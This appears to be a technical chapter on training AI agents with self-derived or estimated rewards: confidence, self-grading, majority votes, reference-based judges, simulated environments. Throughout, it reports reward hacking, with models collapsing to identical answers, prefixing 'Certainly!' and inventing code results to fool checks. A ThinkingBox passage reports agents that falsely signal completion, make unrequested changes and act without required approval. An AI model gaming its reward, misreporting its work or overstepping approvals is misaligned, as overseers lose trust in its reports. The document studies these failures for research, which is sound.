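Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems and two tests of programming, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval:

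| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse than rewarding correct answers in mathematics but better in programming, which was not part of the training. The researchers attribute the programming result to rewarding the whole reasoning process and not only the final answer. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. It had produced repetitive text before training, and much of the improvement must therefore come from learning to write coherently.

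Other measures of confidence have obvious loopholes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short outputs, since every extra token lowers the product. In the tests by He and colleagues, a model trained on this reward gave shorter and shorter answers. Models rewarded for low average uncertainty per token learned to repeat predictable text. Training with self-certainty or majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

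### Self-grading

A model can also grade its own finished work. The simplest version prompts the policy a second time with the question $x$ and its answer $y$, and asks for a verdict $v_\theta(x,y)$:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[v_\theta(x,y) = \text{correct}].$$

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the model itself for feedback. Training for Kimi K2, a later open-weight model, included a self-critique stage. When a model grades its own outputs, the grader can change with every training update, unlike the separate judges described earlier.

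Self-grading is most promising when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, finding the right sum takes search but checking it takes only arithmetic. When He and colleagues tried self-grading on this puzzle, the grades became less accurate around step 200, which they interpret as the policy trying to exploit the grader. Grading accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and the true success rate rose throughout. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from above 60% to over 80% and worked with both grading prompts they tried, while the version without instruction tuning worked with only one.

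When an agent grades its own live flight booking, it has no more evidence than it had when it made the booking. If it picked the wrong month because of a misunderstanding, it may repeat that misunderstanding when grading.

### Collapse in longer runs

The early gains often don't last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on majority votes with a model trained on correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the models' best results were about equal. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, they improved at a similar rate at first, but the model trained on votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while its reward suddenly rose.

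The collapsed model wrote a string of essentially random tokens and then gave nearly the same final answer to every question. This is an optimal strategy when the reward is for agreement among the model's own answers, because identical answers always agree. A flight-booking agent trained this way could get the maximum reward by always reporting that no flights are available.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

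- Stopping early, based on correct answers to just 1% of the problems, kept performance close to its peak.
- Taking the votes once, from the untrained model, and keeping them fixed made training much more stable, with similar results.
- Using only the easiest third of the problems, which can be chosen by how strongly the model's answers agree, allowed training to continue for three passes through the data.

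*Co-rewarding* (2025) takes an approach related to the second remedy. It derives the reward from a different version of the question or from a model other than the current policy, which makes it harder for the policy to create agreement.

Tuning the training settings is not enough to keep training stable. He et al. tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence, varying four training settings, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Their most stable combination still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The size of the training set mattered more: training with majority voting as the reward remained stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. The method is therefore better suited to adapting a model to a small set of questions than to training it on a large one.

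The team also proposes using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning on correct answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The team defines collapse as the point where under 1% of rewards match the true ones. Measuring this requires correct answers, although the team says the test needs none.

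These experiments cover mathematics and puzzles, not long agent rollouts. Collapse would be harder to notice in agent training if no correct answers were available for comparison. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that a rising internal reward can hide such failures.

### Gains from random rewards

Even the early gains may say little about the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about correctness. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved by these amounts:

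| Attempts that received a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points. Random or wrong rewards generally improved Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data was collected, rewards based on something other than correct answers changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

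Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions before training, although it couldn't run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" improved its score by 15 points without any training.

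Random rewards produce advantages that average zero, so it is less clear why they would strengthen a habit at all. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can shift a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 before clipping stops it, but clipping never stops it from rising, because its upper limit is 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 is held between 0.016 and 0.024. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, the model no longer improved reliably.

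Others disagree, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two competing explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other is that strong models from any family can improve under random rewards, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. The review leaves the question open.

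Whatever the cause, the result weakens the case for self-derived rewards, because much of the evidence for them comes from Qwen models. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL on other model families and often found no gain, although Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain for Llama on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the model's prompt, which requires no training.

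### Relabelling what the agent did

All these rewards can sharpen an ability, which means making a model do reliably what it already does some of the time. This is useful for a model that is often right but inconsistent. But if a model answers from memory, its votes, confidence and grades contain no new information about the correct answer $y^*$. Once the question and the model's parameters are fixed, the reward $r$ depends only on chance:

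$$I(r;\, y^* \mid x, \theta) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Agents are different because their rollouts contain observations. A vote among agents that have read an airline's prices can draw on that information indirectly, though no answer is checked against the page. Hindsight relabelling uses the observations directly. It identifies the task that the rollout did accomplish and trains the agent on the rollout as a success at that task. For example, if an agent was told to book a flight for 12 June but booked one for 12 July, its rollout is a good demonstration of how to book the 12 July flight.

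Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this idea for web agents in *NNetNav*, without starting from a task at all. A language model explores a website in the role of an invented user. After every four actions, the same model, with a different prompt, reads a summary $\delta_\tau$ of how the pages changed and writes an instruction $\hat{g}$ that would explain them. A third prompt scores the match as $s(\hat{g}, \delta_\tau) \in \{0, 1\}$. If the score is 0, exploration stops. If it is 1, the system saves the rollout with its instruction and continues, up to 40 actions. The agent then learns by behaviour cloning:

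$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(\hat{g},\tau):\, s=1}\ \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{a}_t \mid h_t, \hat{g}).$$

A model that explores a site before writing instructions for an agent can avoid impossible tasks. If it works only from the front page, it might ask the agent to delete a post that the agent has no permission to delete. It also can't ask about things that appear only deeper in the site.

Murty and colleagues collected about 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites and used them to train Llama-3.1-8B. Its success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena, where programs check the outcome, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, where a language model judges tasks done on live sites. The best score on each benchmark came from training only on that benchmark's sites. A 70-billion-parameter model produced the demonstrations, so the smaller model was also learning from a stronger one. When a smaller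 model learned from its own demonstrations, its success rate on WebArena rose from 1% to 5%.

Much of what the agent learned was specific to the sites it had visited. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, it succeeded in 26.3% of tasks after training on WebArena's sites and 9.6% after training on live sites. On Amazon, it succeeded in 24.4% of tasks after training on WebArena's sites and 43.9% after training on live sites. Learning how particular sites work would explain this pattern more easily than sharpening general habits would.

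Relabelling still depends on the model's judgment. If the labeller overlooks the date, it may describe a July booking as a June one, and the scorer, which is the same model, may accept the description. Because exploration includes unhelpful steps, the system also asks the model to choose a better action $\hat{a}_t$ for the training data at each recorded page, given the new instruction. This action may differ from the one the agent took, but the next recorded page still shows the result of the original action, so the data contain no evidence that the replacement would have worked.

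## Building checkable substitutes for open-ended tasks

Hindsight relabelling means looking for a task that a finished rollout accomplished. Designers can also change the task before the rollout so that a program or model can score the result. To train an agent to book travel, they might ask it only for a price that somebody has already looked up, build a mock airline with a database that a program can read, or have a language model play the airline. Each substitute makes the reward easier to compute but differs from the job people want done.

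### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

Many questions in law, medicine or business have a known good answer, but no program can reliably recognize that answer in different words. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid the comparison with a method called VeriFree. The model reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The trainer then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ and calculates how probable the model finds it:

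$$R = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the question is again the price of the cheapest direct flight with a checked bag, and the reference answer is "210". The model makes four attempts, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average of the other three (the probabilities are invented):

| Reasoning | Probability of "210" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the fare and adds the bag | 0.9 | +0.53 |
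| Adds the bag but is less sure of the fare | 0.8 | +0.40 |
| Is unsure whether the fare includes a bag | 0.2 | −0.40 |
| Forgets the bag | 0.1 | −0.53 |

If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average result of letting the model answer and checking what it wrote:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]\big] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

For the second attempt in the table, a checker would return 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree always returns 0.8, so its updates are less noisy.

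VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning, and weights this training term by the answer's probability given that reasoning. Some earlier methods gave the term a fixed weight of 1. In the paper's example, the model's reasoning leads to seven apples when the correct answer is six. A fixed weight would train the model to write "6" after an argument for 7, while VeriFree gives this example little weight because "6" is improbable after that reasoning.

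On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. Accuracy reached 65.9% when the model was trained with a separate verifier model. On smaller models, the two methods differed by no more than about half a point, so VeriFree's clearest advantage is that it needs no verifier model.

Assuming a single correct string is a weakness, because good reasoning may lead the model to prefer "$210" or "210 dollars", leaving less probability for "210". Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, which limits the problem but also excludes most open-ended work.

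Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, make the reward less sensitive to wording by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the average $r'$ that the model gives the answer without any reasoning:

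$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1), \qquad r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*} p_i.$$

If the reasoning raises the average from 0.7 to 0.8, the reward is 0.1. The subtraction matters less in GRPO because $r'$ is the same for every attempt at a question. $r'$ therefore cancels out, unless some reasoning makes the answer less probable and the clip sets the negative difference to zero.

With Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 35.6 to 42.3, while a reward from answer-checking rules reached 38.5. With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR's lead was smaller, 53.6 against 52.6. Yu's team also reran VeriFree on the Qwen model and got 49.4.

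However, averaging can hide a large drop in the probability of one important word. In a 30-token legal answer, one word may decide whether a contract is valid, but if the model's probability for that word falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls by less than 0.03. For planning a weekend in Chicago, a reference plan would be a poor guide under either formula, since most other good plans would not make its text probable. For a booking task, both rewards measure whether a rollout makes some text likely, so they can't confirm that the agent bought the ticket.

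### Showing the reference to a judge

A judge model can recognize a correct answer even when its wording differs from the reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with people's. The judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with one written by GPT-4o. They also needed to be told how to use the reference. Earlier prompts that supplied one but gave little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8% agreement.

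Weak judges gained most. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral-7B but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers then used references to train two models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote an answer to each of 60,000 instructions, and each model first cloned these answers. It then wrote five answers of its own per instruction, acted as judge to compare them in pairs, and trained with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. The scores come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, on which a strong language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4:

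| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Cloning the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Cloning, then judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Cloning, then judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Cloning, then a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

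The references helped far more as demonstrations than as a guide for the judge. Training Llama to imitate them added 28.9 points on AlpacaEval, while showing them to the judge added 5.6. Judging with references worked about as well as using a separately trained reward model, and it didn't require collecting preference labels.

Both models benefited substantially on coding and mathematics, but Qwen gained less on creative tasks. A single reference says less about quality when many different answers would do. The prompt also tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. This limits padding in factual answers, but it could penalize a weekend plan for a good idea that the reference lacks. (Turning the reference into a rubric, as in the medical experiments described earlier, can work better.)

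### Building a hotel with readable records

For a booking, the trainer mainly lacks access to the records. A designer can solve this by building the business. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that simulates customer service and office support. Each task has a starting database, tools, company policies, a language model playing the customer, and checks hidden from the agent. When an attempt ends, the system runs the task's $m$ checks on the final records and on the changes the agent made. Check number $i$ gives a result $c_i$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the score is the product of the results:

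$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_m.$$

The score is the product of the individual checks, so a single failed check makes it 0. An agent that moves the right guest to the right room but also refunds another customer scores 0. Two agents that reach the correct records through different tool calls both score 1.

Inspecting the records reveals failures that don't show in the conversation. In Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a guest that it has requested a quiet room, but the booking's special-requests field is still empty. Such cases are common. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports on 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed something, received no error from its last tool call and ended with a message that signalled completion. In 43%, it had made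 a change that nobody requested.

The company then used the same kind of check as a reward for Qwen3.8-27B. It first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 tasks that the model seemed able to solve between 8% and 90% of the time, since unanimous groups teach GRPO nothing. Training lasted 50 steps, with eight attempts per task. The test was a separate benchmark of 507 tasks, each attempted 20 times:

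| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The agent became more reliable without solving a wider range of tasks. In one test task, a traveller asks to swap a suite for a deluxe room, which requires a manager's approval. The untrained agent made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. The trained agent never did, and in 19 attempts every record was correct.

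This reward also depends on implementation details. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, a version of ThinkingBox for its training software keeps the grading code and credentials out of the agent's reach. It also reports infrastructure failures separately, so a server fault doesn't count against the agent.

The simulated customers are cooperative and never change their goal, unlike many real ones. The checks cover only what their designers thought to specify. The benchmark checks the records on all 507 tasks but the agent's final message on only 30, so on most tasks an agent could be rude or explain the policy badly and still get full marks.

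### Generating terminal tasks in bulk

Building such worlds by hand is slow. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) automates the work for terminal agents. A language model writes a task together with private notes on the exact files and values a correct solution should produce. It then builds the environment and checks that everything the task needs is present, with up to three rounds of repairs. Next it writes the final tests, and the system confirms that they fail before any work has been done. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the system keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. About half of the candidates fail this step, which left 3,255 tasks.

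The researchers trained three models with PPO and a reward of 1 for passing the tests. The table gives success rates in per cent on held-out tasks from the same generator and on the human-written TerminalBench 2.0:

| Starting model | Generated tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 2.2 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with demonstrations | 42.6 → 59.0 | 1.1 → 6.7 |

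Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 points on generated tasks but only 1.2 points on the public benchmark, or about one more task out of 89. A smaller gain is expected because the benchmark is much harder, but the paper calls the improvement substantial, which hardly fits this model's result.

The filter explains part of the limitation because it removes every task that o3 can't solve, and o3 solved roughly half of the remaining tasks in all 16 attempts. The filter also can't catch tests that are too lenient. If the tests check only that a report exists, o3 will pass them and the task will stay in the training set.

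Later projects have tried to create more such tasks and improve their quality. *SETA* (2026) released over 4,500 terminal environments. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes methods that adjust the tasks as the agent improves, to keep them difficult but solvable. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* prioritises the fidelity of its environments over their number.

### When a model plays the environment

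A language model can also simulate the environment. It reads the history and the agent's latest action, writes the page that the action would produce, and decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. Nobody has to build a website for the agent to practice on, and a mistaken purchase spends no real money. The agent learns from these simulated responses, unlike the agents discussed earlier, which learned to predict what a real environment would return.

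*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduces DreamGym, in which a simulator reasons about the task, the history and the agent's latest action before writing the next state. DreamGym also generates new tasks suited to the agent's current ability. The paper reports consistent gains in simulation and after agents move to real environments.

A simulator can make mistakes that a database wouldn't. If the simulated airline accepts "31 June", the agent never learns to handle the error message a real site would show. If it confirms a booking after the agent has skipped the passenger's name, the agent may learn to skip the name. ThinkingBox has records to check against, but a purely simulated airline may have only the text its model has written so far. The final reward then depends on one model's judgment of a booking that exists only in that text.

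Simulation is most attractive when the real result can be measured but measuring it is very expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a model to propose changes to how developers train other language models. Testing one proposal can take about 45 hours on a high-end GPU. At that rate, a training run with 25,600 proposals would need 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They instead gave GPT-6 Sol 100 real experiments in its prompt, had it predict how much each proposal would help, and used the prediction as the reward.

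The following equation shows how the predictor's errors reach the trained model. Let $g$ be the real gain from a proposal $a$ and $\hat{g}$ the predicted one. Leaving out the paper's scaling and clipping,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[g(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[\hat{g}(a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[g(a) - \hat{g}(a)].$$

Training increases the first term on the right without measuring the second. The simplest way to increase the first term may be to choose proposals that the predictor overrates, which makes the second term more negative.

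In one case, the predictor scored a change to the optimizer of NanoChat, a small language model, between +0.7 and +1.25, while the real result was −1.46. Suppose this proposal is in a group with three others whose predicted and real gains are all 0.2. If its predicted gain is 1.0, the bad proposal gets an advantage of +0.6 and the others get −0.2 each. With the real gains, it would get −1.25 and the others about +0.42, so the error reverses the direction of all four updates. In the experiment, the share of NanoChat training proposals that made this kind of change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

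When its prompt contained the same 100 experiments throughout training, the predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early on but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues therefore paused training at intervals, ran some of the proposals the predictor rated highest, and added the real results to its prompt. With these updates, its accuracy at step 128 was 61%.

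After 96 training steps and 200 real experiments, the model's proposals lowered the prediction error of ordinary language models by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, which had 300 experiments in its prompt, lowered it by an average of 0.0062. However, 39% of the trained model's proposals made the language models worse.

The choice of experiments seems to matter. Giving the predictor 200 experiments at the start and never updating them led to an average gain of 14.8, while updating them with randomly chosen proposals led to only 10.8. The researchers suggest that random choices can miss overrated proposals or add misleading results. But the 100 extra experiments in the fixed set were also random, so chance may explain some of the difference.

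This remedy works because somebody can eventually run the experiment and add the result. For a travel plan or a legal memo, the only result available might be another person's opinion.

### Whether skills carry over

Training on substitutes is useful only if the skills carry over to the original open-ended tasks. A direct test would train an agent on checkable tasks alone and have people grade its memos or travel plans before and after training. The studies of VeriFree, RLPR, ThinkingBox and Endless Terminals instead mostly measured transfer from one set of checkable tasks to another.

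Some of these results are encouraging. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.9 on four general benchmarks. The average was 52.6 for SimpleRL-Zoo, a version that other researchers had trained on mathematics, and 54.7 for a version trained on general questions with rule-based rewards. Training on mathematics alone therefore produced a gain nearly four-fifths as large as training on general questions did. Transfer also worked in the other direction. RLPR used no mathematics questions in training but raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 78.0%.

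However, the size of such gains is uncertain. On MMLU-Pro, Yu's team measured an 8.8-point lead for SimpleRL-Zoo over the untrained Qwen model, while Zhou's team measured a 3.4-point lead for what appears to be the same pair of models. The experiments described earlier also showed that Qwen models can improve under random rewards, so some of the apparent transfer may come from habits such as using the expected format.

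The ThinkingBox results depend on the model. Microsoft trained on business domains, tools and policies that differed from the benchmark's. Its 27-billion-parameter agent improved in all five benchmark domains, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. Li and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter model gained 22.0 points in retail and 10.7 in hotel bookings, but at most 4.0 in insurance, banking and consulting. Microsoft hasn't measured transfer to unrelated kinds of work.

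Other agents have shown similarly narrow gains. In the DRACO experiments, training on AppWorld's test programs added 10.6 points on AppWorld but only 1.8 on the banking tasks. The coding critic described earlier comes closest to a test against people's judgments, though it is a critic rather than an agent. It learned only from test results and couldn't predict which code would stay in users' projects.

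Transfer may depend on shared skills. Research agents trained on open questions also got better at short factual ones, probably because both require good searches. An agent that learns to recover from a failed database lookup could use the same skill while preparing a memo. But a check on records gives the same reward whether the agent's message is clear or confusing, so training with it does not directly encourage better writing.

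Developers can test transfer on their own tasks for much less than a training run costs. They could collect 100 pairs of travel plans, one from before training and one from after, and ask people which they prefer without saying which is which. If people preferred the trained agent's plan in 60 pairs, that would be about two standard errors above an even split.

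## How training exploits an estimated reward

If an agent can learn to cause a judge's errors, its reward can rise while its work gets worse, whereas random errors mostly slow learning. A judge's error rate therefore doesn't determine whether the judge is safe to train on.

### Random errors

Suppose a judge passes a failed rollout with probability $a$ and rejects a successful one with probability $b$, regardless of what else the rollout contains. A success then earns $1-b$ on average and a failure earns $a$, so the expected difference is

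$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b.$$

With a correct check, the difference in average reward between successes and failures is 1. With the earlier judge, which is right 90% of the time on both, successes earn 0.9 on average and failures earn 0.1, so the difference is 0.8. The average update therefore favours success, even when the agent succeeds only 10% of the time and half of the judge's rewards go to failures.

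*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how the judge's errors affect GRPO. The expected advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by $(1-a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the judge's errors reduce this gap from $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$ to $0.8/0.384 \approx 2.08$.

Their model of training predicts that an agent will eventually become as accurate as it would with a correct check if $1-a-b$ is positive, learn nothing if it is zero, and get worse if it is negative. In an experiment on Python tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model switched between improving and getting worse where the theory predicted. Qwen3-VL-30B missed more than half of the failures in the earlier comparison of judges, but its value of 0.46 means that even it would be usable by this measure.

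The eventual result can take a long time to reach. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model in these experiments scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With $1-a-b = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected successes and 14.6 when most were accepted failures.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the test results of simple programming problems. In their main experiment, they reversed the results of a whole group of attempts at once. Qwen3-8B scored 0.890 without added errors. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that score when they reversed up to 20% of groups, lost about 2 points at 30%, and did much worse at 40% and above. They tested on only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

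Reversing a whole group is a mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is still $1-2p$ times the correct one. Judges can also err on single attempts, which creates differences where none exist. If all eight attempts in a group fail and the judge passes each with probability 0.1, the chance of reinforcing at least one failure is $1-0.9^8 \approx 0.57$. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors.

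Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong. The formula gives 0.4 for that error rate, which should at worst make learning slow.

### Cheap judges and expensive ones

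Real judges don't make purely random errors. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 judges to apply the rubrics. Three stronger models then graded the trained models' answers. The researchers claim in the subtitle that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but they compared existing judges and did not add errors of a known size or type.

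Some cheap judges worked very well. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost an estimated 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B and 133 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference judges. Across all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma averaged 1 point below the one trained with the best judge. However, the researchers singled out Gemma after seeing these results. They also tried a simple rule, choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy. This lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 points on the full mix of medical questions, where it captured less than half of the available improvement.

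Agreement with the reference judges was an unreliable guide to training results. As a judge on the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76 and produced one of the best trained models. Qwen3-8B had about the same F1 score when it judged its own answers, but training left it worse than before. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, so their figures wouldn't show how a judge's errors changed as the policy adapted to it. They also didn't test specifically for exploitable biases.

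### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built one predictable mistake at a time into an otherwise correct check. The table gives the typical results, with percentages from *Checking the Checkers*, which reports 85.6% accuracy with a correct check.

| Mistake in the check | What the model learned | Effect on true accuracy |
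|---|---|---|
| Rejects a common answer format | To use another format | Slower improvement |
| Rejects answers in English | To write in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | Slower improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | To get close | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly!" | Stopped at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write code it couldn't run and make up a result | Fell to 0.6% |

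Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the model could avoid the rejected format and still had to get the sum right, whereas accepting incorrect answers removed that need. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed the check that accepted close answers, so GRPO could learn almost nothing from comparing the answers in a group.

The results for "Certainly" and "python" differ because the two words go with different habits. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$ as

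$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage each answer would get from a correct check. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so their true advantages are $+1$ and those of the other four are $-1$. If the pattern appears in three right answers and one wrong one, $C(t)$ is $+0.5$. If it appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, $C(t)$ is $-0.5$.

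When a rewarded pattern was common, accuracy usually leveled off too early if the pattern had a positive value, but it collapsed if the value was negative. Rare patterns with negative values did little harm because the correct part of the reward made them even rarer during training.

The formula for random errors can't predict such a collapse because it assumes that every failure is equally likely to pass. Suppose 10% of a model's answers use Python and are all wrong, while 22% of its other answers are right. Suppose also that the check accepts every correct answer and every Python answer. It then wrongly passes about 12% of the failures, so $1-a-b$ is about 0.88, which looks better than the judge with 90% accuracy. But a Python answer always gets a reward of 1, while any other answer gets 0.22 on average, so training makes Python answers more common until the model gets almost nothing right.

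Training with a check that has a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. When Egashira's team halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors in only one direction, the check made fewer mistakes at first, but the final accuracy was lower. This is probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Ordinary judges have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the opening phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve it. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

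Researchers had studied the same problem in chatbots trained on human preferences, where it became known as overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for it in 2022 and showed that a reward model's score can diverge from a separate measure of quality as training continues.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

A rubric gives a policy many separate criteria to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), a Scale AI study, measured how often this happened when Qwen2.5-7B trained on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers but never supplied a training reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical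 criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

A rising reward can reflect real improvement, exploitation or both. To separate them, Mahmoud's team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria for which the policy had just gained credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,X_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}.$$

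$N_k(t)$ is 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint. $X_k(t)$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If an answer gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria, and the panel unanimously rejects four and splits on a fifth, the exploitation rate is 40%. The researchers call the measure conservative because it ignores split decisions.

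| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

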